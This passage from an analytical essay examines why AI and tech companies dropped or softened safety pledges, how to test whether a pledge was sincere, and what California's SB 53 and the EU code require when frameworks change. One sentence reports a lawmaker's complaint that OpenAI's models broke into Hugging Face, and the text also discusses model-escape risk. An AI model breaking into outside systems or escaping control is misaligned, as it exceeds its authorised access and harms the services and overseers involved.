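| Facebook: binding user votes | Company rules that required a vote | Deletion | 7 months after | Votes rewarded quantity of comments; regulators now oversaw it | Proposed in advance | Comment period and webcasts |
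| Etsy: outside certification | Voluntary certificate | Certificate given up | 2½ years after | Changing legal form was complicated and untested | Announced | Its own goals |
| Google: no AI for weapons | Management policy | Deletion | 20 years after | Global competition and national security | New text announced, deletion not mentioned | Weighing benefits against risks |
| xAI: two numerical limits | Management policy | Deletion | 18 days after | None | New text, no explanation | Its own view of acceptable risk |
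| OpenAI: 20% of computing power for a safety team | Public announcement | Apparently unfulfilled | Not yet listed | None | None | Other teams took over the work |
| Zhipu: publishing a safety framework | Voluntary promise to governments | Apparently unfulfilled | Still missing 1 month before | None | None | None |
| Airbnb: reviewing every home | Chief executive's announcement | Goal of verifying all homes missed | Deadline 5 days after | Unclear | Warning in the prospectus | Narrower checks in five countries |

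The timing affects which explanations are plausible. A private company preparing to sell shares may soften a pledge to attract investors or because its lawyers advise it to. After listing, it has already raised the investors' money, but shareholders can press for higher profits and managers' own wealth can rise and fall with the share price. A company that never carries out a pledge may not have made any decision about it.

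The policies that replaced these commitments look much the same before and after listing. Google, Etsy, xAI and Anthropic each gave up a firm rule or an outside check and relied more on their own judgement. Anthropic offered the most in return, including reports that outsiders sometimes review. Companies made this kind of change nine months before a listing and twenty years after one, so a coming IPO can't be the only reason.

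It mattered more whether anyone outside the company had to agree to the change. Most of these companies could drop their pledges without asking anyone. Facebook had to ask its users, but it had set a turnout threshold that let it ignore their answer. OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its new structure, and in return it took on safety duties that it can't withdraw alone, which none of the other companies did.

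### The argument from dates

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* makes the best case that money changed Anthropic's policy. The essay, by a software engineer who had recommended the company to others, presents the company's valuations alongside the history of its pause commitment.

| Date | Valuation | Pause commitment |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | About $4 billion | Published |
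| September 2025 | $183 billion | In force |
| 12 February 2026 | $380 billion | Dropped 12 days later |
| 28 May 2026 | $965 billion | Gone; draft registration statement followed in 4 days |

The dates are public, and the engineer does not guess at private motives. He says he is not claiming that the valuation caused the change. He also accepts the reasoning of Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He concludes that a fast-growing company will drop any commitment that becomes a disadvantage, however sincere its people are, which is a claim about competition more than about going public.

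The sequence is weaker evidence than it looks because Anthropic's valuation kept rising, so any later change happened at a higher valuation. For example, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports as the valuation rose from $183 billion to $380 billion, but few people would conclude that investors had asked for stricter reviews. Anthropic also kept the pause commitment through a 46-fold rise in its valuation, although it narrowed the commitment during that time, and dropped it after the valuation had roughly doubled again.

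Better models could cause both the policy and the valuation to change in the same months, even if neither affected the other. More capable models bring in more revenue and raise the valuation. When it announced the September 2025 round, Anthropic (2025) reported that its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in eight months. More capable models also bring a company closer to the danger thresholds at which it might have to pause.

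People can also use the same dates to support opposite stories. On 4 June 2026, three days after announcing its draft registration, Anthropic published a report warning that AI was speeding up its own development and urging the world to keep the option of slowing down. Tech Trenches notes that some readers saw warnings like this as a way to raise the valuation or keep competitors out. But if a weaker pledge and a stronger warning near a share sale both show that a company is courting investors, almost anything it does at that time would count as evidence. In September 2025, the month of the $13 billion round, Anthropic also announced that it would stop selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, which meant turning away paying customers.

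### How often chance would produce a match

A company that frequently raises money will seem to time its policy changes around fundraising even when it doesn't. Suppose a company has 10 financing events in 1,000 days, and we call a revision suspicious if it comes within 30 days before or after one. Each event then has a window of about 60 days. If the windows don't overlap, they cover about 600 days, or 60% of the period.

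Now suppose the company revises its safety policy eight times, on dates picked at random. Each revision has a 40% chance of missing every window. The chance that all eight miss is 0.4 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 0.00066. The chance that at least one falls inside a window is therefore

1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 99.9%.

On average, about five of the eight would look suspicious, although the company paid no attention to its fundraising when it chose the dates.

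Anthropic's dates in 2026 give a similar result. From 1 January to the first day of trading on 19 November, it had five major financing events: the rounds of 12 February and 28 May, the draft registration of 1 June, the public S-1 of 26 October and the listing itself. The 30-day windows, some of which overlap, cover 181 of the 323 days, or 56%. The company revised its policy five times in that period.

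| Revision | Nearest financing event | Within 30 days? | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 12 days after the $380 billion round | Yes | Much looser |
| 2 April | 49 days after the same round | No | Slightly looser |
| 29 April | 29 days before the $965 billion round | Yes | Tighter |
| 26 May | 2 days before the same round | Yes | Unclear |
| 8 July | 37 days after the draft registration | No | Mostly looser |

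Three of the five revisions fall inside a window, close to the average of 2.8 expected if the dates were random. Random dates would produce at least one match 98% of the time, and three or more about 61% of the time. The result is similar if the windows are narrowed to two weeks either side. They then cover 31% of the period and contain two revisions, compared with an average of 1.6 by chance. Adding Anthropic's smaller deals with business partners could only widen the coverage.

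The direction of the changes doesn't fit the suspicion well either. Of the three revisions near a financing event, one was the clearest tightening of the year. Two of the three revisions that loosened the policy came at other times.

The calculation shows that we should expect a match in dates whether or not fundraising influenced the revisions, but it does not rule out that influence. Five revisions are too few to detect a modest effect, and the February revision mattered more than the other four combined. If investors had caused only that one, the table would look the same.

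The publication date may also be a poor guide to when a company made its decision. Karnofsky had been pushing for the February change for about a year. Anthropic dates one goal in its new Roadmap to 19 February, a week after the round closed, so it had probably drafted much of the new approach while it was raising the money or earlier. Investors may have known about the change before they paid, or the company may have decided on it before they were involved.

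Dates are more useful for ruling out explanations. For example, xAI and Google had already listed when they dropped their pledges, so neither can have done so to attract buyers in an IPO.

### Six rival explanations

If the dates can't settle the question, the content of each change may help. For each explanation, the table gives an outcome we would expect from that explanation but not from the others.

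| Explanation | What would set it apart | Good fit | Poor fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor pressure | Investors ask for the change, or gain profit or control from it | OpenAI's profit cap | Google's weapons pledge |
| Legal caution | Wording softens where investors could sue, but practice stays the same | Airbnb's warning about unverified homes | xAI's limits, removed after the IPO |
| Competition | Pledges that slow a company down go or become conditional on rivals, while cheap ones stay | Anthropic's pause commitment | Facebook's votes |
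| Government pressure | The pledges that go are those that obstruct a government customer | Google's weapons pledge | Anthropic's limits on military use |
| A costly promise falling due | The change comes shortly before the company would have to pay | Etsy's certificate | xAI's limits, kept for ten months after a model exceeded one |
| Learning from a poor design | The company identifies a fault first, and the new version fixes it, sometimes by being stricter | Anthropic's testing rules of 2024 | xAI's limits, removed without a reason |

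OpenAI's profit cap is the only case here in which investors are recorded as demanding the change itself, and their demand was about who would receive the profits. Anthropic's investors may have asked for changes in private. But if they had been pressing steadily for a weaker policy, we would not expect the company to tighten it a month before raising $65 billion, or to pause the release of new advanced models eleven days after its shares began trading, as Eadicicco reported it did. Already having the investors' money by November might explain the pause, but not the tightening in April.

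The pause delays the next model by at least six weeks, which also contradicts a forecast that critics made in February. After the rewrite, Mowshowitz wrote that many people now expected Anthropic to make some effort, "but nothing that would much interfere with business plans". Investors seem to have had more influence on the muted language about safety that Mowshowitz found in the S-1.

Anthropic replaced its pause commitment with long Risk Reports, in which it makes many factual claims and admits failures. Investors can check these claims and possibly sue over them. A company guided mainly by fear of lawsuits might also have dropped the commitment, but it would have published less.

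Competition fits Anthropic's rewrite better. The company dropped the rule that could have made it stop while rivals went ahead, and kept or added duties that slow it down little. For example, it promises in the current policy to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed its main procedures. In November Amodei still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

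Competition is a weaker explanation for the six-week delay, since no agreement required rivals to wait too. However, OpenAI had publicly slowed its own work in August, so waiting may have become less of a disadvantage. Competition could also lead one company to soften its commitments after another does. Williams and Freund worried that others would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. xAI removed its limits four months later but gave no reason, so there is no evidence that it was following Anthropic's example.

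Government pressure does not fit Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. In February 2026, the same month it dropped the commitment, the company refused a Pentagon demand to allow any lawful use of Claude. If it had been revising its policies to please the government, it would have dropped its limits on military use first. The explanation suits OpenAI and Google better, because they removed restrictions on military work and later took on more of it. OpenAI removed its restrictions in January 2024, a year before President Trump returned to office, so a change of administration is not needed to explain its decision. Governments also pushed for stronger safety commitments when the attorneys general set safety conditions for OpenAI.

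A promise is easy to keep until it requires a company to give something up. Etsy let its certificate go when the deadline for changing its legal form arrived. Anthropic narrowed a security standard in May 2025, eight days before that standard first applied. It later dropped the pause commitment, two weeks after writing that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a lower threshold for AI research. It announced 259 days later that it had met the policy's most important threshold. This explanation also accounts for the survival of the charter's purpose of benefiting humanity, which has never clearly forced the company to give anything up.

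Poor design explains some of the smaller revisions. In 2024 Anthropic concluded from its first year with the policy that it needed more flexibility and a better way to track its compliance. The first change loosens a policy and the second tightens it, as we would expect from a company that was honestly learning from experience. Poor design is a less convincing explanation for the change to the pause commitment. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic credits the old version with forcing safety work forward, but the new goals are not binding.

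The evidence on the February 2026 revision best supports two explanations together: the promise was close to becoming expensive to keep, and competition made it more expensive. Investors may have mattered indirectly, because a developer that falls behind will find it harder to raise the huge sums it needs, but no public record shows that they asked for the change. The reasons differed in the other cases. OpenAI's investors did ask for an end to the profit cap, Etsy faced a deadline, and Google wanted to be free to do national security work. xAI has not explained itself, and none of the six explanations clearly fits the removal of its limits.

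### Pledges that never make the news

Almost every case is in the comparison because a company withdrew a pledge or failed to carry it out. Companies that listed and kept their pledges rarely make the news, and leaving them out can make listing look dangerous even if it is not.

Suppose 1,000 companies are about to list and another 1,000 are not, and each has published one safety pledge. In each group, 50 companies soften their pledge during the year, so a coming IPO makes no difference. But reporters look more closely at companies that are about to sell shares, so they report 40 of the 50 cases in the first group and only 10 of the 50 in the second. Someone who relies on the news stories will conclude that an IPO makes softening four times as likely.

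Critics have the same reason to pay attention around a listing. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement by scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders on 18 November, the day before trading began. The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. By contrast, xAI gave up its benefit corporation status while it was private and had no listing in sight, and nobody outside the company noticed for fifteen months.

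Constantin (2026), in *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*, reports that five days before the public S-1, Amodei defended the company by pointing to its sacrifices, including holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away firms under Chinese control. These facts are useful, but a list of sacrifices that a chief executive picks before a share sale is as selective as a list of broken promises that critics pick.

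Routine successes get little attention from either side. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach its goal for finding jailbreaks, and when it reached the goal early, it moved it to a web page of previous goals. Pledges that companies quietly drop are just as easy to miss, as the study of climate targets found. News reports therefore over-represent well-known companies that withdraw a pledge openly, such as Anthropic, and under-represent companies like Zhipu.

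A fairer comparison would start from a list of promises and then check what happened to each one, whether or not it caused a scandal. METR's list of published frameworks makes this possible for the Seoul commitments, and Wang and colleagues did the same for companies' promises to the White House.

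## How to judge whether a commitment was genuinely held

Comparing a company's promises with its actions shows which ones it kept, but not whether it meant them, because a company can break a promise it made sincerely or keep an empty one that requires no sacrifice. People who argue over whether a company "genuinely held" a commitment are often asking different questions. They may be asking whether its leaders meant the pledge when they made it, whether the company acted on the pledge while it was in force, or whether it kept the pledge once doing so required sacrifice.

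### Which records bear on each meaning

The best evidence that leaders meant a pledge is what they wrote to each other at the time. Outsiders usually see such writing only after a lawsuit, as with the private notes of an OpenAI co-founder. Evidence from a trial can also be used outside the case. In *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), the Economic Security Project reports that more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups cited evidence from the Musk trial when they asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement with OpenAI. But lawyers choose the passages that help their side, and a company that nobody sues may never have to release its records. Board minutes can show whether directors discussed what a pledge might require the company to give up, though companies rarely publish them. Leaders may also disagree, so one executive's doubts do not prove that the whole company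 was insincere.

Budgets and staffing are better evidence of whether a company acted on a pledge. If the invented drone maker promised independent crash tests, its accounts should include payments to a testing firm. These records would show that the company paid for the work, but not that managers took the results into account. AI developers seldom publish such records, so outsiders had to rely on unnamed staff to learn that OpenAI's safety team had not received the computing power it was promised.

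Whistleblowers can reveal lapses that documents don't show, although they may know only their own team's work or have a grievance. California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects fewer of them than its publicity suggested. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The new protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a breach would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Reports under the new rules are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the attorney general will publish an anonymised annual summary, which may not contain enough detail to link a complaint to a particular pledge.

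Delayed products and lost contracts are the main evidence that a company kept a pledge when it was costly. Delays are ambiguous because a company can say it is holding a product back for safety when the product is unfinished. Regulatory filings are more reliable, but they may mention only the delays that matter to investors. Some pledges are never tested. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its pause commitment before the commitment required it to pause, so nobody can know whether it would have paused.

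A pledge can pass one of these tests and fail another. Etsy remained certified for five years, which suggests that it acted on its standards, but it gave up the certification when keeping it required a difficult change of legal form.

### Why cheap promises reveal little

A promise is weak evidence of a company's sincerity if an insincere company would have made it too. Suppose one drone maker cares about safety and another cares only about its reputation. Publishing a pledge to ground unsafe models requires no sacrifice from either, so customers can't tell the companies apart by reading it.

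Suppose each company has a model that fails its crash test. Grounding it would lose $8 million in sales and earn $5 million in goodwill. The company that cares only about reputation would lose $3 million, so it keeps the model flying. The other company also values preventing injuries at $6 million, so it comes out $3 million ahead and grounds the model. Economists call grounding the model a costly signal, because an insincere company would lose too much by imitating it.

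If the goodwill were worth $10 million instead, both companies would ground the model, and customers would again learn nothing about their motives. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide by itself. It also matters how much the company got back, and whether a company with no interest in safety would have made the same choice. By this standard, Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use is stronger evidence of a genuine commitment than its restricted release of the Mythos model, because the restricted release was also good advertising. A company also takes some risk when it words a promise precisely and gives outsiders a way to check it, because a breach becomes easier to prove.

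### Why a company may break a promise it meant

Time inconsistency means that the best plan today may no longer look best when it is time to carry it out, even if the planner's values have not changed. Suppose the drone maker's managers expect their pledge to bring in $10 million of orders from cautious customers. They think grounding a failed model would cost about $4 million, so they sincerely intend to ground it.

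Three years later, the company's best-selling model fails. Grounding it as promised would cost $50 million. The company has already received the early orders, and breaking the promise would lose it perhaps $20 million in future business. The same managers, with the same values, now have a financial reason to break the promise.

The managers could have made the promise harder to break. If they had signed a contract with a $40 million penalty, breaking the promise would have cost $60 million in total, more than grounding the model. Managers who expect to be tempted later, and who want a pledge to survive, have reason to make it hard for themselves to change, so the procedure for changing a pledge matters when judging sincerity.

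Anthropic described much the same problem before SB 53 took effect in January 2026. When it announced its compliance framework for the law, it wrote that developers would be unable to quietly abandon such commitments "once models get more capable, or as competition intensifies".

But a company can leave itself a way out in good faith, because a strict rule can turn out to be wrong. If the drone maker's crash test proved faulty and the company could not change its pledge, it would have to ground safe aircraft. Williams and Freund also argue that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. This is a good reason to revise a pledge openly.

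### A procedure for checking a pledge

The order of these steps matters because it is easy to start with the motive and then read the text to fit it.

1. **Fix the exact text.** Find the full wording on the date in question, including definitions, exceptions and footnotes. Headlines often turn an aim into a promise, as happened with Airbnb's plan to verify homes. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording "ambiguous" and used the model's safety report to clarify what it had meant. When wording has two reasonable readings, record both, and note which one the company encouraged before it had anything to lose.

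2. **Compare the versions.** Read the old and new texts side by side instead of relying on the company's summary. The February edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the one that Anthropic published in April have the same section headings, but the company had redefined its threshold for automated AI research in between. A copy made by someone outside the company is best. Companies' own archives are useful too, and Anthropic hosts a saved copy of its voluntary commitments page, but a company decides what to keep in its archive.

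3. **Find who could change it.** Look for the people who had to approve the revision and whether they also made the original pledge. Etsy's certification lapsed under a new chief executive, so the decision reveals little about what his predecessor had meant. Sundar Pichai ran Google both when it adopted its weapons pledge and when it dropped it, which makes that revision more informative about the same leader's priorities. Check too whether a board must approve a change or only sees it. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it wrote to comply with AI laws, the legal department oversees updates. It presents material ones to a board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than requiring the committee's approval.

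4. **Look for costs borne.** List what the company gave up while the pledge was in force, and whether it knew the price in advance and could have avoided paying. Then ask what it got in return. Include the cheap ways out that it declined, since these are easy to overlook. The date of a revision adds little here, because a company that raises money often will make many of its changes close to a financing.

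5. **Test the stated reason against earlier statements.** A reason is more believable if the company gave it before it needed an excuse. Anthropic had written about competitive pressure before it cited competition for dropping its pause commitment, so it did not invent the reason afterwards. For the same reason, it cannot easily present that pressure as a surprise. Check also whether the reason explains the whole revision. OpenAI's wish for simpler usage rules did not explain why it had to remove its ban on military work.

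6. **Check what replaced the pledge.** Ask whether an outsider could catch the company breaking the new version, and who would do the checking. Facebook replaced binding votes with comments and webcasts, which gave users a way to complain but no power to block a policy. A replacement that fixes a known fault and still restricts the company suggests that it learned something. Return a year later to see whether the company delivered it, since announcing a replacement is cheap as well.

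An investigator may finish reviewing the evidence without knowing what the company intended. It is then more accurate to report what the company did, for example that it acted on a pledge for two years and withdrew it before the pledge first required a sacrifice, than to call the pledge sincere or insincere.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far new evidence should change a belief, in this case the belief that a company meant its pledge when it made it. The figures below are invented to show the method.

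Imagine 1,000 companies with similar pledges. We start by assuming that 600 of them meant the pledge, which is a prior probability of 60%. We also assume that 40% of the sincere companies later soften it, because circumstances change, and that 80% of the insincere ones do. So 240 sincere companies and 320 insincere ones soften their pledges. If all we know about a company is that it softened its pledge, the chance that it had meant it is

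240 ÷ (240 + 320) ≈ 43%.

The softening lowers our confidence from 60% to 43%, which is a long way from proving that the pledge was a sham.

We then learn that the company bore a large cost for the pledge before softening it. Suppose that half of the sincere companies that softened their pledges had done so, compared with a tenth of the insincere ones. That leaves 120 sincere companies and 32 insincere ones, so the probability becomes

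120 ÷ (120 + 32) ≈ 79%.

In this example, the evidence that the company bore a cost outweighs the evidence that it softened its commitment, because sincere companies were five times as likely as insincere ones to have borne the cost, while insincere companies were only twice as likely to soften. The answer depends heavily on those assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | After the softening | After the evidence of cost |
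|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 79% |
| Only 30% of companies meant the pledge | 18% | 52% |
| 80% of companies meant it | 67% | 91% |
| Sincere companies soften as often as insincere ones (80%) | 60% | 88% |
| Sincere companies rarely soften (10%) | 16% | 48% |
| Insincere companies often bear the cost too (40%), for publicity | 43% | 48% |

A sceptic who starts at 30% and an admirer who starts at 80% still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but by less than before. The result depends heavily on interpreting the sacrifice correctly. If the sacrifice was also good publicity, as in the last row, learning about it raises the probability by only five percentage points.

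Researchers can count softened pledges, but nobody can look up these likelihoods because we can't tell which companies were sincere. Trying a range of values is therefore better than defending one answer. The calculation also goes wrong if we count the same evidence more than once. Three newspaper articles about one product delay are a single piece of evidence, and treating them as three independent sacrifices would raise the 43% to about 99%.

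The 79% applies only to the company's original intent. Even if the pledge in the example was sincere, the company later softened it, and anyone who relied on it lost the protection.

### What companies must disclose when a framework changes

Two sets of rules now require AI developers to record changes to their safety frameworks. California passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and set up a working group to propose an alternative (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Ziosi explains in *Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that companies design their own safety practices under the law and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

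The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains, but developers who don't follow it must still meet their duties under the Act.

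| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | "Material" modifications | Any update |
| What the company must provide | The new text and a justification | A changelog of how and why the text changed, with version number and date |
| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, in unredacted form |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the company confirms the update |
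| Regular review | At least once a year | At least once a year, including any failures to follow the framework |
| Who enforces it | California's attorney general | The AI Office, under the AI Act |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

SB 53 is more useful to the public because it requires publication. It also obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to mislead people about whether they do (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a reason, and the law sets no standard for how good the reason must be. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, points out that the law also doesn't define "material modification", so a company could decide that a redefined threshold is too minor to report.

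Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. If a framework is weak, a duty to follow it requires little of the company. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave the weakest, from the developer Cohere, only 8%.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a watchdog or a customer who finds a breach has to persuade that office to act. The maximum fine of $1 million is small for the largest developers. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. Bad publicity or a shareholder suit over a false claim of compliance could cost far more.

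The European rules give regulators more information and stronger powers. A company has to review its own failures to follow its framework, so the AI Office may learn about lapses that never appear in the framework's text. But the public may see much less, since the code asks companies to publish a summary of the framework only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix problems and impose fines, according to the Chinese business report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with worldwide sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Members of the public can file complaints, and people who work with AI developers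 can report breaches confidentially.

It is less certain that the AI Office can use these powers well. Its model evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and has to deal with companies that spend billions developing their models. The European lawmaker Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

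### Compliance documents and voluntary policies

Anthropic and OpenAI each maintain two safety documents, one for regulators and one they call their own policy. The important promises may be in the document that is harder to enforce.

Anthropic's legal document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, and it describes the Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pause commitment, as voluntary. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. The law's duty to publish a justification probably didn't apply, but Anthropic explained the change anyway. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic had supported making developers "publicly accountable for the commitments made in their frameworks", backed by fines. A company with two documents can support that principle and still keep its most demanding promises out of the one the law covers.

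OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said it included practices that went beyond legal requirements. One of those practices is the duty to halt development of a Critical model, which has no explicit equivalent in the new framework. There, OpenAI promises only that it will not release a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable.

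The split also makes it harder to tell whether a company has complied. In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised in its legal framework to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, but had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed both models under its Preparedness Framework. The company replied that it was "confident" it had complied.

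The wording of the framework partly supports OpenAI. OpenAI commits to estimating risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four categories, and describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The missing labels are therefore not clearly a breach.

The complaint about loss of control is stronger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model, and it counts a model escaping its developer's control as a catastrophic risk if that could cause enough harm. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it currently estimates this risk. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework includes no such assessment, so the results OpenAI published under it may not be enough. OpenAI could answer that its tests for AI self-improvement cover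 part of the danger, but readers would still need to see its conclusion about the rest.

SB 53 also forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general could therefore seek a penalty if a company claimed to be following its voluntary policy when it knew it was not. The company could avoid that risk by withdrawing the policy.
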